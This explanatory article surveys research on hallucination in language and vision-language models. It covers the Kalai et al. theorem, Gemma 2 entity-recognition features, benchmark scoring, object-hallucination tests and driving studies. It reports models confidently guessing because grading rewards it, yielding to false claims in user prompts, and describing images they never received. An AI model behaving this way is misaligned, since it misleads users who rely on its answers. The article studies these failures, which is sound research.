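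The researchers also asked three chat products for the title of Kalai's dissertation, without web search. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek's answer was about "interactive machine learning", at Harvard in 2005, and Llama's was about learning and playing games, at MIT in 2007. None gave the right title or the right year, 2001. But all three titles are believable for a researcher in machine learning, so the models had apparently learned something about Kalai's field but not the details of his dissertation.

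In other cases the model has learned the fact but fails to retrieve it. Ferrando and colleagues cite work that separates two such faults, in which either the early layers attach too little information to the name or the later layers fail to extract the right item from it. Kalai and colleagues mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction can't give it in the other. For example, it may have learned who someone's mother is but be unable to name that mother's child. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested models on names with more than one meaning, such as "Amazon", which can be a river or a company. Models of that time chose the right meaning 85 percent of the time on average, and as little as 75 percent when the prompt gave few clues, although they often had the knowledge they needed.

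A retrieval failure is more like the perception errors than an invented birthday is. The model's weights contain the evidence for the right answer, but the model uses it badly, as a detector does with a camera image when it mistakes a shadow for a truck. A reader can't tell from the wrong answer alone whether the model failed to retrieve the fact or never stored it, but rephrasing the question can sometimes bring out a stored fact.

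Letter counting is different again, because the question contains everything needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, and Meta's assistant and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7. The models receive the word as pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted reliably. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as the researchers assume, V3's errors come from how it processes the word rather than from a missing fact.

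A language model's design can make an error unavoidable. A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only "out of" in both cases, so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". It will be wrong at least half the time over the two sentences, however much text it learns from. By contrast, the network that could not recognise stars and moons by shape could have learned the right rule, but it learned a shortcut instead.

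A language model copies some false answers from its training text, which contains many errors. "Confabulation" describes these answers less well than it describes the invented birthday, because a copied falsehood has a basis, though a bad one. The closest parallel in machine perception is an image classifier that learns wrong labels and reproduces them. According to Kalai and colleagues, further training of the base model reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

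### Known and unknown names inside the model

If a model could detect that it lacks a fact, it could decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked for signs of this ability in Gemma 2. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

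They then used sparse autoencoders, the tool that other researchers applied to Whisper's encoder, to find features that separated the two groups. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, in all four categories. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while its counterpart was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The clearest features were in the middle layers. The unknown-name features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

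The researchers tested whether these features affect the model's answers by changing them while it responded. They asked the chat version of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every question. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write to that feature, it declined much less often than normal.

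Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could greatly change the response to a single question. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. With the known-name feature strengthened, it invented an answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature instead made it decline a question about a famous player.

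The features also affected how facts reach the answer. Increasing the unknown-name feature made the later attention heads give less weight to the name, even a famous one, so they had less information to extract. Increasing the known-name feature made them give the name more weight.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which was not trained to answer questions, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. They infer that the later training linked refusals to a signal that was already there. If so, a language model's abstention is partly a by-product of learning to predict text, whereas an object detector's depends on a threshold that engineers set.

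The pushes were about twice the size of the model's normal internal state at that point. They show that the feature can control refusals, but at that strength it may have effects it never has in normal use. Removing the feature gives better evidence because it adds nothing artificial. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. According to the summary in *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, Haiku declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress that default. Haiku normally declined to say which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. When the researchers switched on the features for known answers, it replied that he plays chess.

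Haiku could make the same mistake without any tampering. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. According to Anthropic, his familiar name suppressed the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper of his. The same failure could also explain the invented titles for Kalai's dissertation, if his name was familiar enough to suppress a refusal but the models could not recall the title. This is only a plausible guess, because nobody has traced those three answers inside the models.

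The experiments differ on how refusal starts. In Gemma 2, a signal for unknown names pushes the model towards declining, whereas Haiku declines by default and a signal for known names pushes it towards answering. The models may work differently, or the two teams may have found different parts of similar circuits. In both models, classifying the name as known or unknown helps determine whether the model answers, and the model can classify the name correctly and still give a wrong answer.

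*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* repeats, in other languages, the steering that Ferrando and colleagues tested only in English. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The steering still worked on this false claim, so the features seem to register that a name is familiar, whether or not what the model has learned about it is true.

Gemma 2 also contained a more general signal of uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues took questions that a chat model had answered without declining, and looked for features whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. The best one was also active on ordinary sentences about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. Given one right and one wrong answer chosen at random, this feature would identify the wrong one about 73 percent of the time,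 compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model's internal state therefore carried some information about the error before it answered.

Whisper failed in a similar way when it kept fluent text despite estimating a high probability that nobody had spoken. In both Whisper and Claude 3.5 Haiku, another signal can override a sign that the output should be empty. The resemblance is limited, because Whisper's signal concerns the sound and programmers wrote the rule that overrides it, whereas Haiku's override developed in training and depends on whether a name is familiar. There is no evidence that the two systems use the same internal operation. Neither Gemma 2 nor Claude 3.5 Haiku is close to the leading models of late 2026.

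### After the first false statement

Once a model has written a false statement, it predicts the rest of the text partly from that statement. DeepSeek's invented dissertation title came with an invented university and year. Each extra detail is another chance to be wrong. If an answer contains ten details and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, the whole answer has only about a 35 percent chance of being right.

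One error can also lead a model to make others. Kalai and colleagues list this effect, called "snowballing", among the causes of false answers. The name comes from Zhang and colleagues' *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). In one of its examples, the researchers asked a model whether 9,677 is prime. It is, but the model answered no and supported this by giving the factorisation 13 × 745, which actually equals 9,685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 divides 9,677, the model correctly answered no.

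The model could therefore have got the second statement right, and made the error because it was justifying the first. This happened often. When the researchers showed the models their false supporting statements in isolation, GPT-4 identified 87 percent of them as false, and the older ChatGPT model 67 percent.

Both models had usually answered yes or no in the first word, before working through the problem. A model that reasons in writing before it answers, such as DeepSeek-R1, may catch its mistake first, but an early error in the reasoning can lead to more errors in the same way. Snowballing can happen only in a system that uses its own output as input. Whisper's decoder and the tracker in a driving system do this, but a classifier that gives a single label to a single picture does not.

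### Why answer training can keep guessing alive

The internal evidence suggests that a model often has some sign that it lacks an answer. According to Kalai and colleagues, one reason further training doesn't make better use of this sign is that most tests of language models reward guessing. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.3 on average, and even a blind guess at a birthday scores about 0.003, so declining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

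Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first declines the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on all 40 and gets 12 right, so it scores 72 but also gives 28 false answers. A developer who compares only the scores will prefer the second model.

The grading can change a model directly through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If "I don't know" never earns a point, that answer becomes rarer. The grading can also affect models through people's decisions, because companies compete on published test scores and choose between versions of a model partly by those scores.

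Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, to see how common such grading is. Nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. They included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, SWE-bench, in which models repair software, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades each answer from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might score lower than a fairly good answer with invented details. A language model also grades answers in several of the other tests, so a confident wrong answer sometimes passes as correct.

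The arithmetic is correct, but the survey is a weaker explanation of how models behave. It describes how ten tests award points, not how any company trains its models, and some of the tests have little to do with factual recall. Training can also have the opposite effect. Google's report on Gemma 2, quoted by Ferrando and colleagues, says that adding examples that encourage refusals improved the model's factual accuracy.

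Some evidence comes from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's graphs of its calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less well afterwards. This is the change one would expect from right-or-wrong grading, but reinforcement learning also changed many other things about the model.

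If the account is correct, language models share a reward for guessing with some perception systems but not others. An image classifier with no "none of these" label also gains nothing by withholding an answer. In driving, however, guessing can be discouraged. Uber's engineers found false alarms so disruptive that they made the car wait before braking. Some systems produce false outputs even though their designers have penalised such outputs heavily, so a reward for guessing can't be a general cause.

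### How often current models give false answers

The fullest current figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test consists of difficult factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities, and a model may decline to answer. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

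At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy. The other figures in this table, marked "about", follow from the published ones by arithmetic:

| Share of questions, in percent | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | about 59 |
| Wrong | about 22 | about 5 |
| Declined or partly right | about 10 | about 37 |
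| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69 | 11 |

On 100 of these questions, Fable would give about nine more right answers than the other model, but also about 17 more false ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer would do. A student who can check answers in a textbook might prefer Fable, but a pharmacist probably wouldn't.

The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so Fable has a rate of 69 percent even though it answers far more questions correctly than wrongly. A model that answered 98 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the other two would have a rate of 100 percent, and one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest published rate, 4 percent, but is not among the top three for accuracy or net score.

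Fable's figures also cover the whole product, not just one network, because a different model answers when Fable's safeguards block a question. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this happened on 9 percent of the questions for the earlier Fable 5.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The best score is now 54, even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Seeing the published questions in training doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because across 86 models the scores on published and unpublished questions were almost the same.

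Much of the progress has come from models getting more answers right, and less from their declining to answer more often. Fable 5 set a record in June 2026 because of its accuracy, not a low rate of false answers. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 had gained seven points over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate had risen by 14 points to 50 percent because it answered more often when it was uncertain. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

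Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

These tests are closed-book, so the model has to answer from memory, without web search or other tools. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of an earlier Anthropic report, describes three such sets of questions, including one of hard questions written by people. The rates should be lower in everyday use, where many questions are easier and the model can often look things up. But the model can also misreport what it finds, and closed-book tests don't measure that.

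Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than the company's previous models to "hallucinate inputs", which means treating something as part of the input when it isn't there. But it gave more wrong answers from memory than Mythos 5 did. This is not a controlled experiment, since many things change between versions of a model, but it suggests that a language model's errors about its input and its errors about the world have at least partly separate causes.

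## A vision-language model describes an object missing from the picture

A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and answers in words. It can misread the picture, as a detector does, or write what usually comes next, as a language model does. Because one system can fail in both ways, researchers can separately change the picture, the question or the network's internal numbers and see which change removes a false statement.

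Most of these models join an image encoder to a language model. *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* (2025) gives the example of CLIP, an encoder that learned to match very large numbers of pictures with their descriptions. The encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts them into the form the language model uses for word pieces. The language model receives the converted picture with the question and writes its answer one word piece at a time, as it would without a picture.

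Bendre, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) that the picture enters only at the input, and a decoder trained on text then generates the description. If the picture shows a crowded street, the score for each possible next word depends partly on the encoder's output and partly on which words tend to appear in descriptions of crowded streets.

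### A dog and a yellow wall

In *VLMine*, Ye, Meyer and colleagues (2024) used LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model with about seven billion parameters, to search driving footage for pictures of rare road users to add to a detector's training data. The model's descriptions of busy city streets often included a dog that was not in the picture. One described a dog crossing the road with a group of pedestrians as "an unusual sight".

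The result looks like a false detection but arose differently. A detector would have had to score a patch of the image above its threshold, whereas LLaVA could output "dog" if it was a likely next word. The instruction probably made the word more likely, because asking for the "uncommon or abnormal" vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in the picture implied that there were some. The repetition also suggests a learned expectation, since the dog kept appearing in the same kind of scene, while a dog-shaped shadow would appear in some streets and not in others. Ye and colleagues relied on this repetition, because their method looks for rare keywords and a recurring invention isn't rare.

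In another picture from the same project, the model mistook a yellow wall for a yellow truck. The picture did contain something large and yellow, so this looks like misread evidence. However, nobody traced either error inside the network. The two sources of error can also combine. A yellow wall is probably easier to mistake for a truck beside a road than in a kitchen.

### Tests that count invented objects

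The first widely used tests counted such errors without identifying their causes. CHAIR, from 2018, compares the objects named in a caption with a human-made list of what the picture contains. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its two scores as the share of captions with at least one invented object and the share of all object mentions that are invented. If a caption names a man, a bench, a bicycle and a dog, but the picture has no dog, the caption counts as false on the first score, and one of its four object mentions counts as invented on the second. CHAIR recognises only 80 kinds of object, so it would miss an invented statue.

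POPE, a 2023 benchmark, tests models with yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a dog in the picture. Some of the absent objects are random, some are common in general, and some often appear alongside the objects that are present. The last group was an early way to test whether a model reports objects because it has learned to expect them. But a model that answers yes more readily will recognise more of the objects present and also wrongly report more of the absent ones, and its total score can go up.

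HallusionBench followed soon after. According to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025), it sorts errors along two dimensions, language hallucination and visual illusion. These roughly correspond to expectation overriding the image and to misreading the image.

### Expected objects and leading questions

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, tried to separate the sources by asking four questions about each picture. One picture of a baseball game shows a bat but no statue or baseball cap. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to each type of question over one set of 3,000 pictures, with the baseball questions as examples. For the last type, an answer is correct if it rejects the question's false assumption.

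| Type of question | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL3.5 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present object: is there a bat? | 94.8 | 98.6 | 94.0 |
| Absent and unrelated: is there a statue? | 91.1 | 94.1 | 97.2 |
| Absent but expected: is there a cap? | 54.6 | 64.9 | 81.5 |
| Leading question: what logo is on the cap? | 6.3 | 41.6 | 64.8 |

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the encoders are generally good enough and that most of the errors come from the language side. The first three rows are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A model that had detected only "baseball game" would produce the pattern in the table, answering yes to the bat, no to the statue and yes to the cap. High scores on bats and statues therefore don't prove that the encoder passed on good evidence about caps.

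The last row is stronger evidence because the picture and the missing object stay the same and only the question changes. But the fourth question requires the model to contradict the person asking, whereas "no" is one of two obvious answers to the third, so some of the drop may reflect a tendency to agree with the user.

*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment. The researchers used only pictures in which a model had counted the objects correctly, so it had evidently perceived the right number. They then asked the model to describe a larger number, such as four waterlilies when there were three. With two to four objects, the three models usually gave the true number. With more than four, the models followed the prompt's false number increasingly often, in up to 80 or 90 percent of cases.

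The models had also assigned lower probabilities to the correct count when there were more objects, even though they had counted correctly. So they tended to give the false number when the visual evidence was sound but weak. Both sources contributed to these errors, which suggests that "misread" and "overridden" are two ends of a scale.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible, disabling heads by replacing each one's output with its average. In LLaVA-OneVision, disabling ten heads cut the share of answers that repeated the false number from 42.6 to 1.4 percent and raised the share with the true number from 45.7 to 77.8 percent, without making ordinary counting worse. Disabling ten random heads from the same layers reduced the share that repeated the false number only to 37.8 percent.

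Many of these heads were in the language model's first layer. Two of the three systems use the same language model with different image encoders, and they shared five of their ten most influential heads. The fault therefore seems to be in the language model rather than in either encoder.

Disabling the heads hardly changed the models' POPE scores, which stayed at 89.3 percent for LLaVA-OneVision and rose by one point for the other two. The researchers present this as a sign that the intervention does no harm. It also suggests that the heads which copy a false number from a question play little part when a model invents an object in reply to a neutral question. If so, even the errors that people blame on language have at least two mechanisms.

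In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the picture and the pressure from the prompt independently. They generated 124 scenes, each with one unexpected object, and also edited an expected object out of each scene. To apply pressure, they put a false claim before the question, with wording that rose from "I suspect" to "I am certain". To strengthen the evidence, they cropped the picture around the unexpected object.

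In four sizes of InternVL2.5, cropping made wrong denials less common and pressure made them more common, whatever the level of the other. The two effects were roughly additive for most sizes, as one would expect if weak evidence and pressure from the text influenced the same decision separately. The larger commercial models were much more robust to the claims. On a robustness scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.2 scored 85 and Gemini 3 Flash 91, compared with 22 for LLaVA-1.5.

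Wang and colleagues, however, use "contextual prior" to mean a statement by the user, not something the model learned from pictures or text. Their test sets the picture against what someone says about it, which only partly substitutes for setting it against common knowledge.

### Damaged documents and missing images

In *Perceptual Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) built DocHallu, a set of 2,671 pairs of original and damaged document images covering three tasks. They counted cases in which a model filled in a damaged or missing part of a document as if it had read it. Every model they tested did this, and more often with numbers than with words. This is probably because the rest of a sentence often reveals a missing word but seldom a missing amount, so a model that fills in a number has as little evidence as one that makes up a stranger's birthday.

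Hwang and colleagues looked for the source of the false outputs using activation patching, which means copying internal numbers from one run of a model into another run and checking whether the output changes. They found that the false outputs were strongly associated with errors from the image encoder, which the text decoder could then amplify. A separate language model that checked the answers reduced users' exposure to false ones by 36 percent on average and by 88 percent at best.

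Khayatan and colleagues attribute the error mostly to the language side, while Hwang and colleagues attribute it to the encoder. They disagree less than this suggests, because they ran different tests. Khayatan and colleagues left the picture alone and changed the question, so the differences they found had to arise in response to the text. Hwang and colleagues damaged the picture, and any effect of that damage has to pass through the encoder first. Even with a perfect encoder, the language model would still have to write that it can't read a smudged total.

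If a model is given no picture, its false descriptions can't come from the encoder misreading one. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions that refer to a picture, for instance about the fracture visible in an X-ray, and sent them without one to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60 percent of the time. With the extra instructions that testers often add to such questions, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

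The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from several kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than normal findings. People who post a photo of a mole for comment usually have a reason to worry, so training on text about such photos may have made the model more likely to report disease.

A model can therefore produce a detailed description from learned expectation alone, much as Whisper's decoder can write a sentence when nobody has spoken. This doesn't show that expectation also causes the errors a model makes when it has a picture, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that Asadi and colleagues offer that explanation only as a hypothesis.

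Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a standard test of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. It answered 456 of them (44 percent) correctly without seeing the images, and 61.5 percent with them. They then removed every question that GPT-5.1 or either of two Gemini models had answered correctly without the image, which left 240. On those, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 percent with the images, below the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. The wording of these questions seems to have still led it towards wrong answers when it had the images. We can't tell from the scores whether it overrode good visual evidence or couldn't make out the images.

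In the same study, a three-billion-parameter language model with no image encoder learned from the text of a large set of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from that set, it outscored the leading vision-language models, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. A high score on questions about images is therefore poor evidence that a model used the images, since it can reach correct answers by the same guesswork that produces false ones.

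When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests. The researchers suggest that the model works in a different mode when it assumes an image exists, but they didn't examine its internal computation.

### Subtracting what the model would say without the picture

If expectation causes the false objects, it should help to measure the expectation and take it away. Contrastive decoding tries to do this without retraining. The model scores the next word twice, once with the real picture and once with a degraded picture or none, and combines the results:

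adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the picture − α × score without it

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment and is often 1. Suppose, using invented figures, that "dog" scores 3.0 and "bus" 2.8 with the real picture, and that "dog" scores 3.5 and "bus" 1.0 without it. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 2.5 for "dog" and 4.6 for "bus", so the model favors "bus" instead of "dog".

Subtraction removes expectations that come from the text, but it can strengthen those that come from the picture. The model may expect a dog only because it has recognised a busy street. Without the picture, the model has no street to recognise, so "dog" might score just 1.0, and its adjusted score would rise to 5.0.

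The methods differ in what they use for the second run. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compares VCD, which adds noise to the picture, with M3ID, which leaves the picture out. Other methods add a misleading instruction, or keep the picture but change how the model processes parts of it.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argued that the early improvements on POPE were misleading. Bendre and colleagues have since looked inside LLaVA-1.5 to find out why, using 9,000 POPE questions. On the VCD run, the model said yes to an absent object 257 times. VCD's noisy-picture subtraction pushed 96.5 percent of those answers further towards yes. It pushed correct answers towards yes by about the same amount, so the effect was a general shift. Adding one fixed number to the "yes" score for every question worked better than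 any of the three methods they tried.

In captions, the gains came from a different part of these methods, which discards words much less probable than the leading candidate and so makes the choice of words less random. With ordinary random sampling, 57.4 percent of LLaVA's captions contained an invented object. VCD left the figure at 57.2 percent, while always choosing the top-scoring word, with no subtraction, cut it to 50.0 percent. Replacing VCD's adjustment with random noise of similar size gave 51.4 percent. Some invented objects therefore result from the random choice of words, but half of the captions still contained one when the model always chose the top-scoring word.

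None of this rules out learned expectation as a cause. The failure may only mean that a noisy picture is a bad way to measure that expectation. Bendre and colleagues found that the noisy run still contained information about whether the object was there, and that the subtraction largely cancelled this information out.

They also found that a simple classifier could read this information from the model's internal numbers from the eighth layer onwards, whereas the wrong "yes" became readable only around the twelfth. This suggests that the model had the evidence but did not use it, much as Gemma 2 showed signs of uncertainty before giving a wrong answer. But a classifier built to find this information may detect traces that the model cannot use. In a poster for the machine learning conference ICLR, Zhang, Li and colleagues report a related problem, in which models often attend to the right region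 of a picture but still answer wrongly. They attribute this to poor processing of what is there.

Chen and colleagues found support for part of the idea in November 2026. They asked LLaVA-1.5 to pick the one correct object from five for each of 2,000 pictures, so a general push towards "yes" could not help. The model chose correctly 71.1 percent of the time. VCD lowered this to 69.2 percent, but a method called AvisC, which alters the model's internal representation of the picture for the second run, raised it to 83.1 percent. AvisC corrected 255 wrong answers and changed 15 right answers to wrong ones.

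The 255 corrections are about 44 percent of the model's original errors. AvisC adds no information about the picture and does not retrain the encoder, so in those cases the evidence for the right object was probably already in the system but was overridden. This result is the best evidence among these experiments that overriding happens with ordinary pictures and neutral questions. The model is old and small, although AvisC also helped the three others tested.

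The longer an answer gets, the more a model can rely on expectation instead of the picture. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) reports that contrastive methods, including M3ID, become worse at keeping the text tied to the picture as the text grows, because more words separate the picture from the next word. Chen and colleagues also had a model continue captions. Adding descriptive words but no new objects to the opening raised the share of continuations with an invented object from 20 to 31.7 percent. The share of object mentions that were invented stayed at about 24 percent, so the richer opening may just have led the model to mention more objects.

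### Questions about the road

Researchers have started using vision-language models in driving experiments, where a car could brake for an object the model invented. In *DrivingBench* (2026), Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let four general-purpose models steer a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a parking lot at low speed. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no attempt by Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6 got past halfway. The car could keep moving while a model worked out its next command, so slow responses, as well as visual errors, may explain some of the failures.

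Most studies instead use questions about road scenes. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, compiled 20,498 questions and tested models with clean pictures, corrupted pictures and text alone. Models often gave plausible answers without proper visual evidence. In one group of questions about what the car was doing, the right answer was "going straight" for about 78.6 percent of the questions, so a model could score well without seeing the picture.

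In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked yes-or-no questions of six open models with two to eight billion parameters. When they replaced the picture with a blank one, the models often still gave confident driving advice instead of reporting that they lacked the information to answer. With real pictures, some explanations cited wet roads or blocked views that weren't in the scene.

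They also added fog, rain or snow to pictures of clear days. On average the models changed their answers in only 29 percent of cases, and the smallest, Moondream, in 13 percent. Not every unchanged answer is an error, since fog doesn't remove a traffic light. A better clue is that all six models did better on night scenes, where the cautious answer is usually right, than on clear days, which should be easier to see. Moondream got 80.2 percent of the answers right at night but only 36.6 percent on clear days.

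On a set of questions about junctions, Moondream was right 92.3 percent of the time when the correct answer was yes and 14.2 percent of the time when it was no. A car controlled by such answers might brake repeatedly at junctions when the road was clear. Its driver would report phantom braking, and an engineer looking for the cause might find no errors in the detector's list of objects.

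## A theorem and a definition that try to unify the failures

Two groups of researchers have tried to describe false outputs in general instead of one system at a time. Kalai and colleagues, who collected the invented birthdays, prove a link between a language model's false answers and mistakes in yes-or-no classification, which is much better understood. Liu and colleagues propose a single definition of hallucination to cover the many now in use. The theorem is too narrow to prove that chatbots and cameras fail alike, even though image classifiers also classify.

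### Generating answers and judging them

A model that never generates a false answer must give every false answer a probability of zero, so its probabilities could be used to tell valid answers from false ones. A model whose probabilities separate the two poorly must therefore generate some false answers, and the theorem gives a minimum rate at which it does so.

A question about a birthday has 366 plausible answers: 365 dates and "I don't know". The correct date and "I don't know" count as valid, and the other 364 answers are false. The theorem assumes that the training text contains only valid answers. Real text contains errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to make the model worse.

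Now imagine a judge, a program that sees a question with one proposed answer and has to decide whether the answer is valid. Half the time the answer comes from the same source as the training text, so it is valid. Half the time it is a false answer picked at random. Any language model can serve as this judge. It accepts an answer if the model gives that answer a probability above 1 divided by the number of false answers, here 1/364 or about 0.27 percent. The theorem then states:

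model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − calibration term

The calibration term is the difference between how often the model and its training text each produce an answer that the judge would accept. If the judge is wrong 10 percent of the time and the calibration term is 0.01, the lower bound on the model's rate of false answers is 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 18 percent.

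The proof has a separate case for each of the judge's two possible mistakes. The judge accepts a false date only if the model gives that date a probability above 1/364. In the judge's test, the same date appears with a probability of only 1/728, because false answers make up half the test. The model therefore generates such dates at least twice as often as the judge wrongly accepts them in the test.

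The judge's other mistake is to reject a valid answer. Valid answers make up the other half of the test, so doubling this part of the judge's error rate gives the share of the training text's answers that fall below the threshold. A well-calibrated model generates low-probability answers about as often as the training text contains them. But at most two of these answers can be valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/364, so nearly everything the model generates below the threshold is false. Adding the two parts gives the formula.

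The bound can be very tight. Suppose that 20 percent of the answers in the training text are "I don't know" and the rest give the right date. The model that also gives "I don't know" 20 percent of its probability, and spreads the rest evenly over 365 dates, gives each date about 0.22 percent. That is below the threshold, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The judge's error rate is 0.40 and the calibration term is zero. The bound is 0.794, and the model's actual error rate is 0.798.

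If the software always picked the likeliest answer instead, the same model would say "I don't know" every time and make no errors. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a badly calibrated model to avoid errors. The software would produce an acceptable answer 100 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the training text, so the calibration term would be 0.80 and the bound would fall below zero.

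Base models usually don't escape it, because their training penalty favours calibration. If the calibration term were large, scaling all the above-threshold probabilities up or down together would reduce the penalty, and training usually makes such simple improvements. But this kind of calibration is weak. It concerns only one threshold, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over every possible answer has it without having learned anything.

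For this reason, Kalai and colleagues consider false answers inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. In a summary for OpenAI, they reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. The theorem sets no minimum rate of false answers for a finished chatbot, because further training may have changed its calibration. Kalai and colleagues use a separate argument about right-or-wrong grading to explain why false answers survive that training.

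### Facts that appear once in training

The theorem's best-known consequence concerns rare facts. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text are each the only mention of a person's birthday, a base model should give a false birthday at least about 20 percent of the time. This assumes that people ask about names in the same proportions as the text mentions them.

The proof holds even if the model remembers every fact it has seen. The share of facts seen only once matters because it estimates how much the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent.

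A model can only guess a birthday that did not appear in its training text. The supplement to the paper's later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proves this by treating the unseen birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. This is valid because nothing in the training text depends on them, and no training method can predict a later random draw.

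The full bound subtracts a correction for chance, (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples the correction is about 0.12, which reduces the 20 percent to less than 8. With a billion it is about 0.005, and the bound is about 19 percent before subtracting the calibration term. The researchers also describe a model that nearly reaches the bound. It memorises every answer in the training text. For other questions, it guesses evenly among the possible answers and declines to answer as often as the text would. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted relationship.

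The result applies only to facts without a pattern, where each right answer is independent of the others. It also gives no useful minimum error rate for facts that appear often in the training text, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong.

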